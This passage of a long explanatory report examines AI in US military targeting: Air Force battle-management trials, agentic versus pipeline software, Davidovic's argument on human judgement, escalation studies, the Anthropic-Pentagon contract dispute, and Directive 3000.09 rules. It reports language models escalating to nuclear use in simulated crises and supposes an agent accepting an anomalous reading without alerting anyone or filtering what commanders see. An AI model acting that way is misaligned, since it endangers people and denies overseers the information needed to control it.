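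Claude also warned that the fast plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of a plan that picks a weapon with an infrared sensor without considering that the sky is cloudy. "Hallucinations" is the wrong word for this error, because the software lacked a fact or didn't use it, and invented nothing. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosts the trials, said that some early experiments went wrong because the Air Force had supplied no weather data, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*.

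According to the official account, the software was nevertheless about as accurate as people, and a single fix would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. Claude's warning and the official account can both be right if the people's plans also had many faults, and the next trial suggested that they did.

### What the 97 per cent measured

In DASH 3, people and software produced whole plans. A bomber, for example, might be able to approach a target from several directions, each requiring different support from tankers, jammers and reconnaissance aircraft. Other problems included moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a Navy vessel that was adrift. Six companies and an Air Force team built tools, and American, Canadian and British operators took part. According to Henley in the Air Force article *Human-machine teaming in battle management*,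 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were workable, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made.

Ohlund described several weaknesses of this comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). His team deliberately gave the operators unfamiliar problems, an hour to solve them and about 20 pages to read beforehand. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The data were unclassified stand-ins for the figures operators normally use. The company with the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its software could process. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

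The comparison is also between the best tool and typical people. The gap would probably have been narrower if the Air Force had picked its best human planner. The other tools' scores would show how much of the 97 per cent came from choosing the winner afterwards. The figure is also less certain if the tool produced few plans. If it got 29 out of 30 right, its true rate could still be as low as 85 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level used earlier for Anduril's four intercepts.

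Weather, which had probably led the earlier software to make mistakes, played little part. The simulation couldn't fully model it, so staff manually announced effects such as a closed airfield or a delay. A tool that still chose infrared weapons on cloudy days might have scored as well as one that didn't.

The Air Force scored its own trial. Researchers from its 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on the operators' performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2, and the wing was also a partner in DASH 3. The published accounts of DASH 3 leave out what made a plan "viable", how many plans each side produced and whether the scorers knew which plans came from software. They also leave out the companies' names, so a buyer outside the Air Force can't tell which product achieved the 97 per cent. DefenseScoop, which watched part of DASH 2, kept the companies anonymous at the Air Force's request.

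Despite these gaps, the trial is decent evidence that software can produce useful first drafts. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who arrived sceptical, said some of its outputs were "about 80% solutions" that she could build on. If a planner has a reasonable draft after one minute, 18 minutes remain to improve it.

The 48 per cent is also worrying because Claude expects people to check the software's plans for the foreseeable future, and operators who produce unworkable plans half the time are poorly placed to spot a subtle fault in the software's. They might still catch such faults, since checking is easier than planning. An exercise with planted errors, like the one suggested for Maven, would show whether they do.

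### Three tools in a row

In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools from different companies in a larger trial, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint (MASH). One tool identified objects of interest, a second matched them with weapons or other capabilities, and a third wrote plans. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team could now do five or six tasks in the time one used to take. Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*.

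Linking tools together saves more time but also compounds their errors. If each of three tools is right 97 per cent of the time, their mistakes are independent and nobody catches any, the final plan is sound 91 per cent of the time (0.97³). At 90 per cent each, it is sound 73 per cent of the time. The Air Force's method divides making an executable plan into 13 steps, and DASH 3 tested one of them. On the same assumptions, 13 tools that each worked 97 per cent of the time would produce a sound plan only about two times in three. People checking between steps would improve on that, but each check would use up some of the time the tools save.

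The latest DASH, in July 2026, added changes to the rules of engagement while the simulation was running. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that it also gave vendors and operators an automatic assessment of each run as it happened. The article credits the tools with speeding up the kill chain but gives neither times nor the share of plans that were workable. It does record a solid gain for the government, which owns the software that connects the companies' tools and can therefore replace one tool without rebuilding the rest. This is close to the arrangement Bondar and Mande recommend after studying Delta.

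### An agent and a pipeline

Some of the tools in these trials used language models, but a tool that answers one question and stops leaves the next step to a person, while an agent keeps working. Davidovic, whose argument about approvals came up in connection with Maven, describes the difference in detail.

A fixed pipeline follows steps that engineers set in advance. The engineers decide what it looks for, which sensor takes priority when two readings conflict, and what score sends a case to a person. The software may use machine learning at several points, but the order of the steps doesn't change. An agent receives a goal instead of fixed steps. Its language model plans a step, uses a tool such as a database or a sensor, processes the result, and repeats the loop until it marks the task as finished.

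Suppose a commander says mid-operation that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks. A pipeline built to report vehicles crossing a line can't help until somebody reprograms it. An agent can interpret the sentence, set itself subgoals such as finding all the trucks and comparing what people near them are wearing, and ask a drone for a closer look. It can decide whether three glimpses of blue cloth are enough to report or whether to keep looking.

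In the launcher story, an agent might detect the odd nine-metre reading without a prewritten rule, look up the launcher's length and request another radar pass, which would be an improvement. But it might also use a record of the same radar's short readings from the week before, treat nine metres as close enough and carry on without alerting anyone.

An agent's memory also makes its work harder to review. The agent may treat two similar convoys differently because one resembles a convoy that preceded an ambush. A reviewer who doesn't know what is in the agent's memory can't easily tell whether the difference came from useful information or a mistake.

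Davidovic uses Anduril's Lattice as her main example of what a language-model agent could take over, but she says there is no public evidence that Lattice runs on one. As far as she can tell, it combines its data through structured pipelines. A Lattice user could still encounter an agent through another company's summarising program.

### What the Pentagon has ordered

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed a strategy that calls for an "AI-first" force and sets up seven lead projects. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Department of War (2026) also accepts in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system does what people intend.

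The strategy calls for new models to be in service within 30 days of their public release. This makes testing harder, because an agent may interpret the same order differently when its model is replaced. If a full test took three weeks, testers would have nine days for everything else, including fixing any problems they found. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute.

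The Pentagon has since launched Agent Network with Palantir and Lumbra, a company founded by veterans. Its agents continuously search intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The agents do not select or strike targets on their own, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. But they decide which of their findings a commander should see, which is what concerns Davidovic.

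Four days after the strategy, the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's instructions, given by voice, text or touch, into orders for a mixed fleet of drones. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan wanted people to command "through plain language" instead of clicking through menus. Entrants face increasingly difficult sprints, and a company that fails one drops out, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026).

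SpaceX and its AI subsidiary xAI entered, and OpenAI supported a bid led by Applied Intuition, which makes vehicle software. DroneDJ (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI's role was to turn voice and other instructions into digital commands, not to operate the drones or handle their weapons. But how a model translates an order can still affect what the drones do. If a commander says "clear that ridge" and means a search, but the model translates it as a strike, the program that flies the drones will carry out the strike as instructed.

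On 19 November the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the programme. A Navy SEAL who helps run it said it "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations", according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The most useful results to publish would be how often each entrant's software misinterpreted an order and how often it requested clarification when an order was ambiguous.

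Demand also exists outside the prize. The Army's 41st Field Artillery Brigade compared targeting plans from an AI tool called CamoGPT with plans written by people (Maxwell, Roger and Davis, *AI in Corps Targeting*). *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions before its leaders and operators are comfortable with agents.

### Davidovic's argument, step by step

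Davidovic is a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Her paper of April 2026 goes further than the familiar complaint that officers approve targets too quickly. It holds that even a careful approval can fail to count as human judgement in the sense that matters. Her reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. People want human judgement in a kill chain for a purpose. It may be safety, holding someone responsible, respect for human dignity or the stability of institutions.
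2. To serve any of these purposes, the judgement must at least help to explain and justify why this target was struck and not another.
3. What mainly explains the choice of a target is the aim of the operation together with the information about the target.
4. When a language-model agent gathers and combines that information, it takes over the initiative (what to look for, and when to ask a person) and the interpretation (what the order and the evidence mean).
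5. The officer's later approval therefore explains little about the outcome, and the purposes in the first step go unmet.

She concludes that militaries can't justify using such agents to combine data or manage battles in lethal operations, though other uses of agents may be acceptable.

Davidovic answers three objections in her paper. One is that people already exercised judgement when they designed and tested the agent. She agrees that nobody needs to decide at every step, but thinks an agent that rewrites its own plan puts too much distance between the designers' intentions and the strike. Another is that people can supervise the agent as it works. She replies that no person could follow so many small decisions, so the supervisor would need a second agent, whose work would also need interpreting.

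The third objection is that an officer still decides whether to fire. Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor. A policeman tells her that the suspect was near the scene and owned the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The policeman's choice of evidence explains why she charges an innocent man, even though she signed the papers.

The comparison is good, but it also suggests a remedy. Prosecutors depend on evidence that the police select, and nobody concludes that prosecutors' judgement is worthless. Many legal systems require the police to hand over evidence that helps the accused, and punish them if they don't. An army could impose a similar rule on software. Before any approval, a program that the agent can't alter would show the officer the age of every report, whatever the agent rejected and the latest image of the site, which at Minab would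 have shown a playground.

A related difficulty for the third step is that commanders have long relied on staffs to gather and sort information. If that makes a commander's approval empty, it was empty before computers. Davidovic can reply that the staff were people, so the chain included human judgement even if the commander added little, and someone could ask the analyst why she left out a report. This reply works well for responsibility and dignity but less well for safety. If an agent left out fewer important reports than a tired analyst, it would be the better choice on safety grounds, whoever was to blame for its mistakes.

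The fourth step is the weakest. Davidovic says that even if engineers write explicit rules for when an agent must consult a person, a language model will have to interpret them. But that depends on the design, because ordinary code outside the model can block a strike order until an officer has opened the source images, whatever the agent outputs. Davidovic herself recommends some safeguards that no language model interprets, which implies that engineers can build them. She also thinks a ban is unrealistic, so her practical advice relies heavily on these safeguards.

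Fixed code can make the agent stop and ask, but it can't guarantee that the agent's summary is fair. It is therefore better at returning the initiative to people than at returning the interpretation. This supports a narrower version of her conclusion. As with the Patriot crews, a check is valuable because it is independent. An approval based only on an agent's summary is worth very little, but one based partly on evidence the agent didn't choose can still be a useful check.

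The agent's purpose also matters. An agent that fetches the latest photographs of a building on request needs much less supervision than one that decides whether the building belongs on a target list. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that criticisms of one kind of military system often don't apply to another, and that critics should say which system they mean. Davidovic mostly does this by limiting her claim to a few uses.

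### Language models in war games

A planning agent could also affect whether a war escalates. Researchers have tested this by having language models play the leaders of rival countries. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but far more aggressive in games with a deadline.

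The deadline result is the most relevant to kill chains, because their makers advertise short decision times. But the models were playing a game that offered nuclear moves, and choosing them had no real-world consequences. Human players also do things in games that they wouldn't do in office.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an earlier study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, tested five models, each in games where it controlled eight simulated countries. All five tended to escalate, often by building up arms, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. Those models are now far out of date, but Payne's results with newer ones are not very reassuring.

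Neither study shows whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, came closer by comparing language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed but differed significantly on some choices. The results also depended on the model and on how the researchers set up the discussion. A military that wants to use an agent for planning would need a similar comparison between its own officers and its own agent, on the decisions it intends to delegate.

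### When two automatic systems meet

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, raised an older worry that doesn't depend on language models or on their behaving aggressively. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he argued that opposing automatic systems might react to each other in ways neither side intended, too fast for people to stop. He drew on the example of the stock market, where trading programs helped to drive American share prices down sharply and back up again within about half an hour on 6 May 2010. A five-second pause on a Chicago exchange helped to end the fall, but there is no equivalent of an exchange that can halt a war.

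Suppose each side's software answers an attack within five seconds by firing 1.5 times as many missiles as it faced. A single stray missile would lead to a salvo of about 58 (1.5¹⁰) after ten replies, within 50 seconds. If people took ten minutes to decide on each reply, the same ten replies would take an hour and 40 minutes, which would give someone time to telephone the other side. If each side fired only 0.8 times as many missiles as it faced, a salvo of 100 would shrink to about 11 after ten replies.

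So the exchange grows because of how strongly each side answers, and its speed determines whether anyone can interrupt it. In principle, one side can break the loop alone by allowing its software two automatic replies and requiring a person to approve the third. But if the attack is real, the delay lets the enemy strike again before anyone responds. This limit is less risky when it applies only to strikes on the enemy's territory, so that the software can still shoot down incoming missiles without approval.

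*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a RAND war game with human players in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unplanned escalation. One game isn't enough to estimate how likely that is in a real crisis, but it shows that the danger exists even when the software has no tendency to escalate.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The January strategy also required officials to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using through Maven, would not accept this. Its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

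Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said on 26 February 2026 that today's AI models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He did not object to such weapons in principle, and said they might one day be critical to national defence. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a supplier decide which lawful operations it could carry out.

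Both positions are reasonable up to a point. A military can't easily rely on a supplier that might object during an operation, and elected governments, not companies, normally decide how a country fights. But Directive 3000.09 permits some autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" would have allowed what the Pentagon said it did not intend to do. If the Pentagon meant what it said, it would have given up little by writing the restriction into the contract.

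Anthropic's restriction would also have left most of Davidovic's problem unsolved. It concerned weapons that choose and attack targets without a person, so it would still have allowed a model to sort the intelligence, propose the target and write the summary for an officer to approve.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon the same day and said the agreement also excluded using its models to direct autonomous weapons.

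Anthropic sued in March, and on the 26th Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures against the company. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate Pentagon designation while it considered the case. The two orders left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies, and neither settled whether the government may punish a supplier for refusing to remove such a limit.

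## US and international rules: does command software count as a weapon?

The phrase "any lawful use" lets the government set the limits. The main US limits on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, a policy the Pentagon writes itself and can change without asking Congress. The directive governs weapon systems, so it covers the software that connects a sensor to a weapon only if that software is part of a weapon system.

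### What the directive requires

The central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, US diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on where the weapon operates. The rule doesn't require continuous control, so a commander who sets the area, the hours and the kind of target before switching a weapon on may already have exercised enough judgment.

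Other, more concrete rules require testers to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended; if it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Its screen must clearly show which actions the operator takes and which the system takes. These rules also cover semi-autonomous weapons. The risk of hitting the wrong target must be acceptable, but it need not be the lowest possible, because that would mean never firing.

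Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. The deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

An important exemption for command software lets a supervised system skip the senior review if it fires only at equipment and is defending a base, or a crewed ship or vehicle, against a fast or massed attack. Supervision is weakest in such attacks. The operator facing thirty drones had less than a second for each. The definition of a supervised system requires that the operator be able to step in before the weapon does unacceptable damage, and it is debatable whether she could.

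The directive excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms and "systems that are not weapon systems". Planning software usually falls into the last category. At Minab, the directive applied to the Tomahawk missiles but, on the usual reading, not to the software that held the target file. Its testing rules therefore did not require anyone to check whether Maven would flag that the intelligence was years old. The laws of war still applied to the people who approved the strike.

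### Four products and one weapon

Suppose a base buys four products from four makers. A tower detects moving objects, and a classifier labels each one. A tasking program sends an interceptor after anything labelled a hostile drone inside a zone that an officer drew that morning. The interceptor flies into the target without anyone approving the individual shot.

None of the four is an autonomous weapon on its own. The tower is unarmed, the two programs have nothing to fire, and the interceptor can't choose a target. Together, they can target a drone and destroy it without further human input, which meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

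The interceptor is hard to classify even on its own. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, and the directive defines an operator as a person. Here a program selected the target, so the interceptor doesn't fit the semi-autonomous category when used this way. It doesn't fit the autonomous category either, because it can't select a target itself. Its maker could still truthfully call it semi-autonomous if the company designed it to take orders from people.

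The answer therefore depends on where the reviewer draws the system's boundary. The directive relies on the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "weapon system", and that definition has long included the related equipment a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. This favours counting all four products, because the interceptor is useless without something to find its targets. A vendor's lawyer could reply that the tower is an ordinary security camera most of the time, and that the interceptor would work just as well with another tower. The wide reading also has no obvious limit, because if every sensor that might supply a track belongs to the weapon, the weapon could be an entire army's network.

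Even if the reviewer counts all four products, the set can still skip the senior review as long as it only defends the base and an operator can stop it. The exemption no longer applies if the base commander uses the set to hunt for missile launchers on a road. The directive forbids commanders from using or modifying a weapon outside the exemptions without approval. A non-exempt weapon with both automatic and manual modes needs the review even if its crew always uses the manual one. This partly prevents weapons from escaping review because of a software setting, provided that somebody tells the reviewers about the setting.

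Counting the whole set as the weapon makes testing much harder. If a base can choose from five towers, four classifiers, three tasking programs and six interceptors, there are 360 possible sets. Testing them all at a week each would take almost seven years, and every new tower would add 72 more sets. But testing each part only on its own would miss faults in how the parts work together. A classifier that works well with one tower's camera might mistake birds for drones when it receives pictures from another.

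Sampling would be a sensible compromise. If testers picked 30 of the 360 sets at random and all 30 worked, they could be 95 per cent confident that at least nine-tenths of the sets would work. Up to 36 could still be faulty, so a base would want to test the set it meant to use before letting it fire by itself.

### How large a group can be

Suppose the base adds an approval button and removes the automatic mode. If the officer approves each drone as a target, the set is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. She may also approve a "specific target group", but the set's category then depends on how broadly her lawyers interpret that phrase.

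| The officer's order | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hit this drone | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| Hit the thirty drones now on the screen | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| Hit those thirty and any that follow from the same launch site | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| Hit any drone of this model that enters the zone | Autonomous | Autonomous |

The last row is the same on both readings because, under the directive, a particular model of tank or aircraft is not a specific group. The third row is contested. The later drones belong to the same attack, but the officer has never seen them, so she has in effect approved a rule for choosing targets. One of them might be a friendly drone returning along the same route.

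The wide reading would let an army fire almost automatically without the senior review. It would also suit vendors, who, as Noah Tan points out in Just Security, tend to describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. The Pentagon could settle the third row with one sentence, such as a requirement that sensors have already detected every member of the group when the officer approves it.

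### An overdue revision

The Pentagon had a chance to write such a sentence after President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. The memorandum ordered a revised directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December. The revision may be late, or the Pentagon may have kept it private, though it cleared the 2023 version for public release.

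There is a good case for a yearly review. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, said that policy on this technology can be out of date within six months, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The worry is that the changes will loosen the policy. One stated aim of the memorandum is to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and people waiting for a weapon could see a three-month review as one of those barriers.

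Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the nine-country study of automation bias, was also the Pentagon official responsible for the last update. He told NOTUS that he was not especially concerned about a new one, because he trusts the military to insist on weapons that work reliably. That is a fair point about weapons that miss or crash, because soldiers notice those failures at once. It is less reassuring about a classifier that is wrong once in 10,000 tracks, because a unit could use it for months before discovering the fault.

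A Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is stricter than the text of the 2023 directive, which sets out how officials may approve weapons that select and engage targets with no further human input. If the department means to keep a person in every loop, it could add that requirement in the revision. According to Just Security, no report shows that the US military has deployed a fully autonomous weapon for attack, but the Pentagon has not directly denied deploying one.

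### Widen the definition or tighten it

Bondar and Mande, the CSIS researchers who compared Delta with American software, want the revision to cover command software explicitly. They would define an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets by itself once activated, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. They argue that the decision to strike is increasingly made in the software, while officials still apply the category to drones and missiles. They warn that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and want the US military to experiment with autonomy now.

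For the four products, their definition would make the tasking program itself an autonomous weapon. Reviewers would no longer have to argue about whether the tower belongs to the system, and a base could change its interceptors without reopening the question of what the weapon is. But a tasking program also moves cameras and schedules supply flights, so a rule that treated it as a weapon in all its uses would slow down many harmless updates. The Pentagon could avoid this by applying the rule only to versions permitted to order a strike.

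Tan would keep the existing categories and tighten their terms. He wants the Pentagon to explain how limited a specific target group must be and to decide how to classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps. Yet he also thinks autonomy may come to reside in a network of connected platforms rather than in any single weapon, a view close to Bondar and Mande's. The directive could satisfy both sides by treating products that together select and engage targets as one weapon system, whoever made them.

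Neither proposal would do much about a program that prepares a target file for a person to approve. Bondar and Mande's definition applies only where no operator intervenes, so it would exclude Maven when an officer clicks to approve a target. They also write that the directive should cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This would cover Maven, but it could also cover a program that forecasts the weather for bombers. If Davidovic is right that an approval can come too late to involve much judgement, decision aids need their own rule. It could require tests for problems that mislead an approver, such as how often the software presents old intelligence as current.

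Congress could also change the definition. One bill, S. 4697, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human input. Another, S. 4656, keeps the directive's "select and engage". Read literally, the "or" in S. 4697 would make the definition cover every homing missile, because once a pilot fires one at a chosen aircraft, it engages that aircraft without further help. Putting thousands of existing missiles in the same category as the V2U would give reviewers far more work and do little to help them identify which weapons need attention.

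### A senator's questions about friendly fire

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, sent Hegseth six questions a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) first asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations" from decision-support software. His wording covers a case the directive handles poorly, in which a person fires because a program mislabeled a friendly aircraft, as the Patriot crew did when it shot down the Tornado.

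He also asked whether enemies might cause such accidents on purpose. American forces depend on bases and air routes in other countries, and a government whose civilians or soldiers had died might withdraw permission to use them. An enemy who understood the classifier could try to provoke a mistaken shot, for example by jamming the signals that identify an allied aircraft as friendly. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, because to find it testers would have to look for ways to make the system attack its own side.

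In his other questions, Gallego asked about protecting civilians in host countries, whether allies are briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys drones for all the services, has anyone working on civilian harm. He asked for answers by 26 June. He had heard nothing when he spoke to NOTUS about a week after sending the letter, though the deadline had not yet passed.

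### The 2027 defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put some of these safeguards into law. Its draft of the annual defence bill, completed on 10 June, would require weapons and military AI to leave commanders with "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would need to be able to supervise covered systems, stop them and take manual control. The draft would also require the senior review by law. It would forbid AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but would still allow it to help choose nuclear targets. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

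A law would be firmer than a policy, because a defence secretary can rewrite a directive but could not remove a duty that Congress had imposed. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision that codifies the directive. But the committee did not precisely define "appropriate levels of human judgment", so a court or an inspector would have the same difficulty with the phrase that officers have now.

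Two clauses would matter more in practice. The first requires records of the data and logic behind each target selection. To comply, an army using Lattice might have to save the operator's map as well as the orders.

The second would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are useful because they are more common than accidents. If a classifier endangers thirty friendly aircraft for every one shot down because of it, investigators who count near misses will detect the problem about thirty times as often. The Army had reports of near misses involving Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War, before the deaths of 2003. A repository would also balance the "risk of inaction" records that Hegseth's counter-drone memo requires.

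The committee would have the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, check the systems, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. With that cut and a new class of software to test, the office would have to test fewer systems or test each one less.

The controls proposed in Congress would extend beyond weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute said they would require some governance of decision-support systems like those used to plan strikes in Iran (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, argue that the efforts in Congress still leave important gaps in civilian protection.

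None of this was law by early December. The Senate withdrew a motion to take up its bill on 23 July (BillTrack50, 2026). The two chambers released separate versions on 8 December and still had differences to settle (Aviation Week, *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*, 2026). It is unclear whether the clauses on human judgement and incidents will survive. One section of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) concerns standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect against small drones. The tower, the two programs and the interceptor would fit that description well.

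### A command for autonomous warfare

In the same June draft, the senators proposed a command for robotic warfare under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Hegseth announced his own version, Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September. It would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters and have some of the powers that normally belong to a service.

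Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October. Creating the command requires legislation, but the memo provides for Hegseth to delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

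When four offices buy four products, each can reasonably believe that somebody else will review the combination. A single headquarters that bought or connected all four could solve part of this boundary problem by submitting them for review as one weapon. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's proposed funding is large enough for it to take that role. The group began with $225 million, and the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for it in fiscal year 2027, CSIS reports.

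The memo says the command's mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems rapidly, which gives it a reason to prefer the narrow boundary and the wide reading of a target group. Under the 2023 directive, the command could not approve its own autonomous weapons because the senior reviewers were outside the combatant commands. The revision will determine whether they still are.

### The talks in Geneva

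No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed one since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The UN wanted a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. In July 2026, Just Security judged that the talks had made modest progress but missed their main goals, partly because governments disagree about what such a weapon is. The convention also works by consensus, so a single member can block an agreement.

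The 2025 version of the negotiators' draft fits the four products better than the Pentagon's directive does. It describes an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. A tower, two programs and an interceptor that work together would meet that description, whoever made them. The draft calls for human judgement and control suited to the context, and for limits on the kinds of target and on where and how long the weapon operates. An officer who draws a zone for one morning would partly meet these conditions.

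The draft doesn't cover most decision aids. If a program proposes a target and a person approves it, a human has intervened, however briefly, so the combination isn't autonomous under the draft's definition. The convention's members were due to consider the negotiators' work at a review conference in November 2026.

Governments discussed decision aids separately, in UN exchanges on military AI in June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), written for those exchanges, argues that such software can weaken the human judgement on which the laws of war depend. Human Rights Watch fears that armies will gradually accept a probability in place of a legal assessment. A commander has to decide whether an attack would cause excessive harm to civilians for the military advantage it offers, while a score of 87% that a truck is a launcher only estimates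 what the truck is. That estimate can still help her judge the attack.

### Who is answerable when the chain fails

Suppose the four-product set destroys an allied helicopter. The tower reported the helicopter's position correctly. The classifier labelled it a hostile drone with a score of 82%, and the tasking program was set to act on anything above 80%. The interceptor hit its assigned target. Each maker can show that its product met its specification, and the officer drew the zone where she was ordered to.

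A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Under the directive, anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and obey the laws of war. A service can reprimand or court-martial an officer who doesn't. But an honest mistake is not normally a war crime, and an officer who had no reason to doubt the label has probably committed no offence.

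Her commander may be just as hard to hold responsible. Military commanders can be guilty if they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing crimes and did nothing. This rule fits software badly because a program can't commit a crime. Just Security also questions whether a commander who approved a tank formation as a target is responsible if the tanks scatter and the drone swarm then attacks something unlawfully.

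Responsibility is easier to assign to a state, because under international law a country answers for what its armed forces do, and an injured country doesn't have to prove which program went wrong. Getting compensation is harder. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which had the Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people aboard. The captain faced no disciplinary action. Relatives of some victims sued the US government and companies that had built Aegis, but a federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because American law bars most suits over combat. In 1996 the US government agreed to pay the families $61.8 million, without accepting legal liability.

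The makers of a modern kill chain could expect similar protection in an American court if their products failed in combat. They answer mainly to their customer, which can demand repairs, withhold payment or buy from someone else. When a chain has four makers, even these remedies require a contract that names who is responsible for making the products work together. When the military runs the connecting software itself, as at Falcon Peak, it becomes the integrator, and it would struggle to blame a vendor if two products worked separately but not together.

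According to Small Wars Journal, Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, thinks Congress is responding to the fear of civilian deaths "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". The senior review identifies some of the people responsible, because three officials must verify before fielding that the weapon's design, testing and training are adequate. If they treat the connected products as one weapon, they must also consider what happens when the classifier passes a confidence score of 82% to a program that acts at 80%. If each product is reviewed separately, nobody has approved that combination, and the officer who drew the zone is the easiest person to blame.
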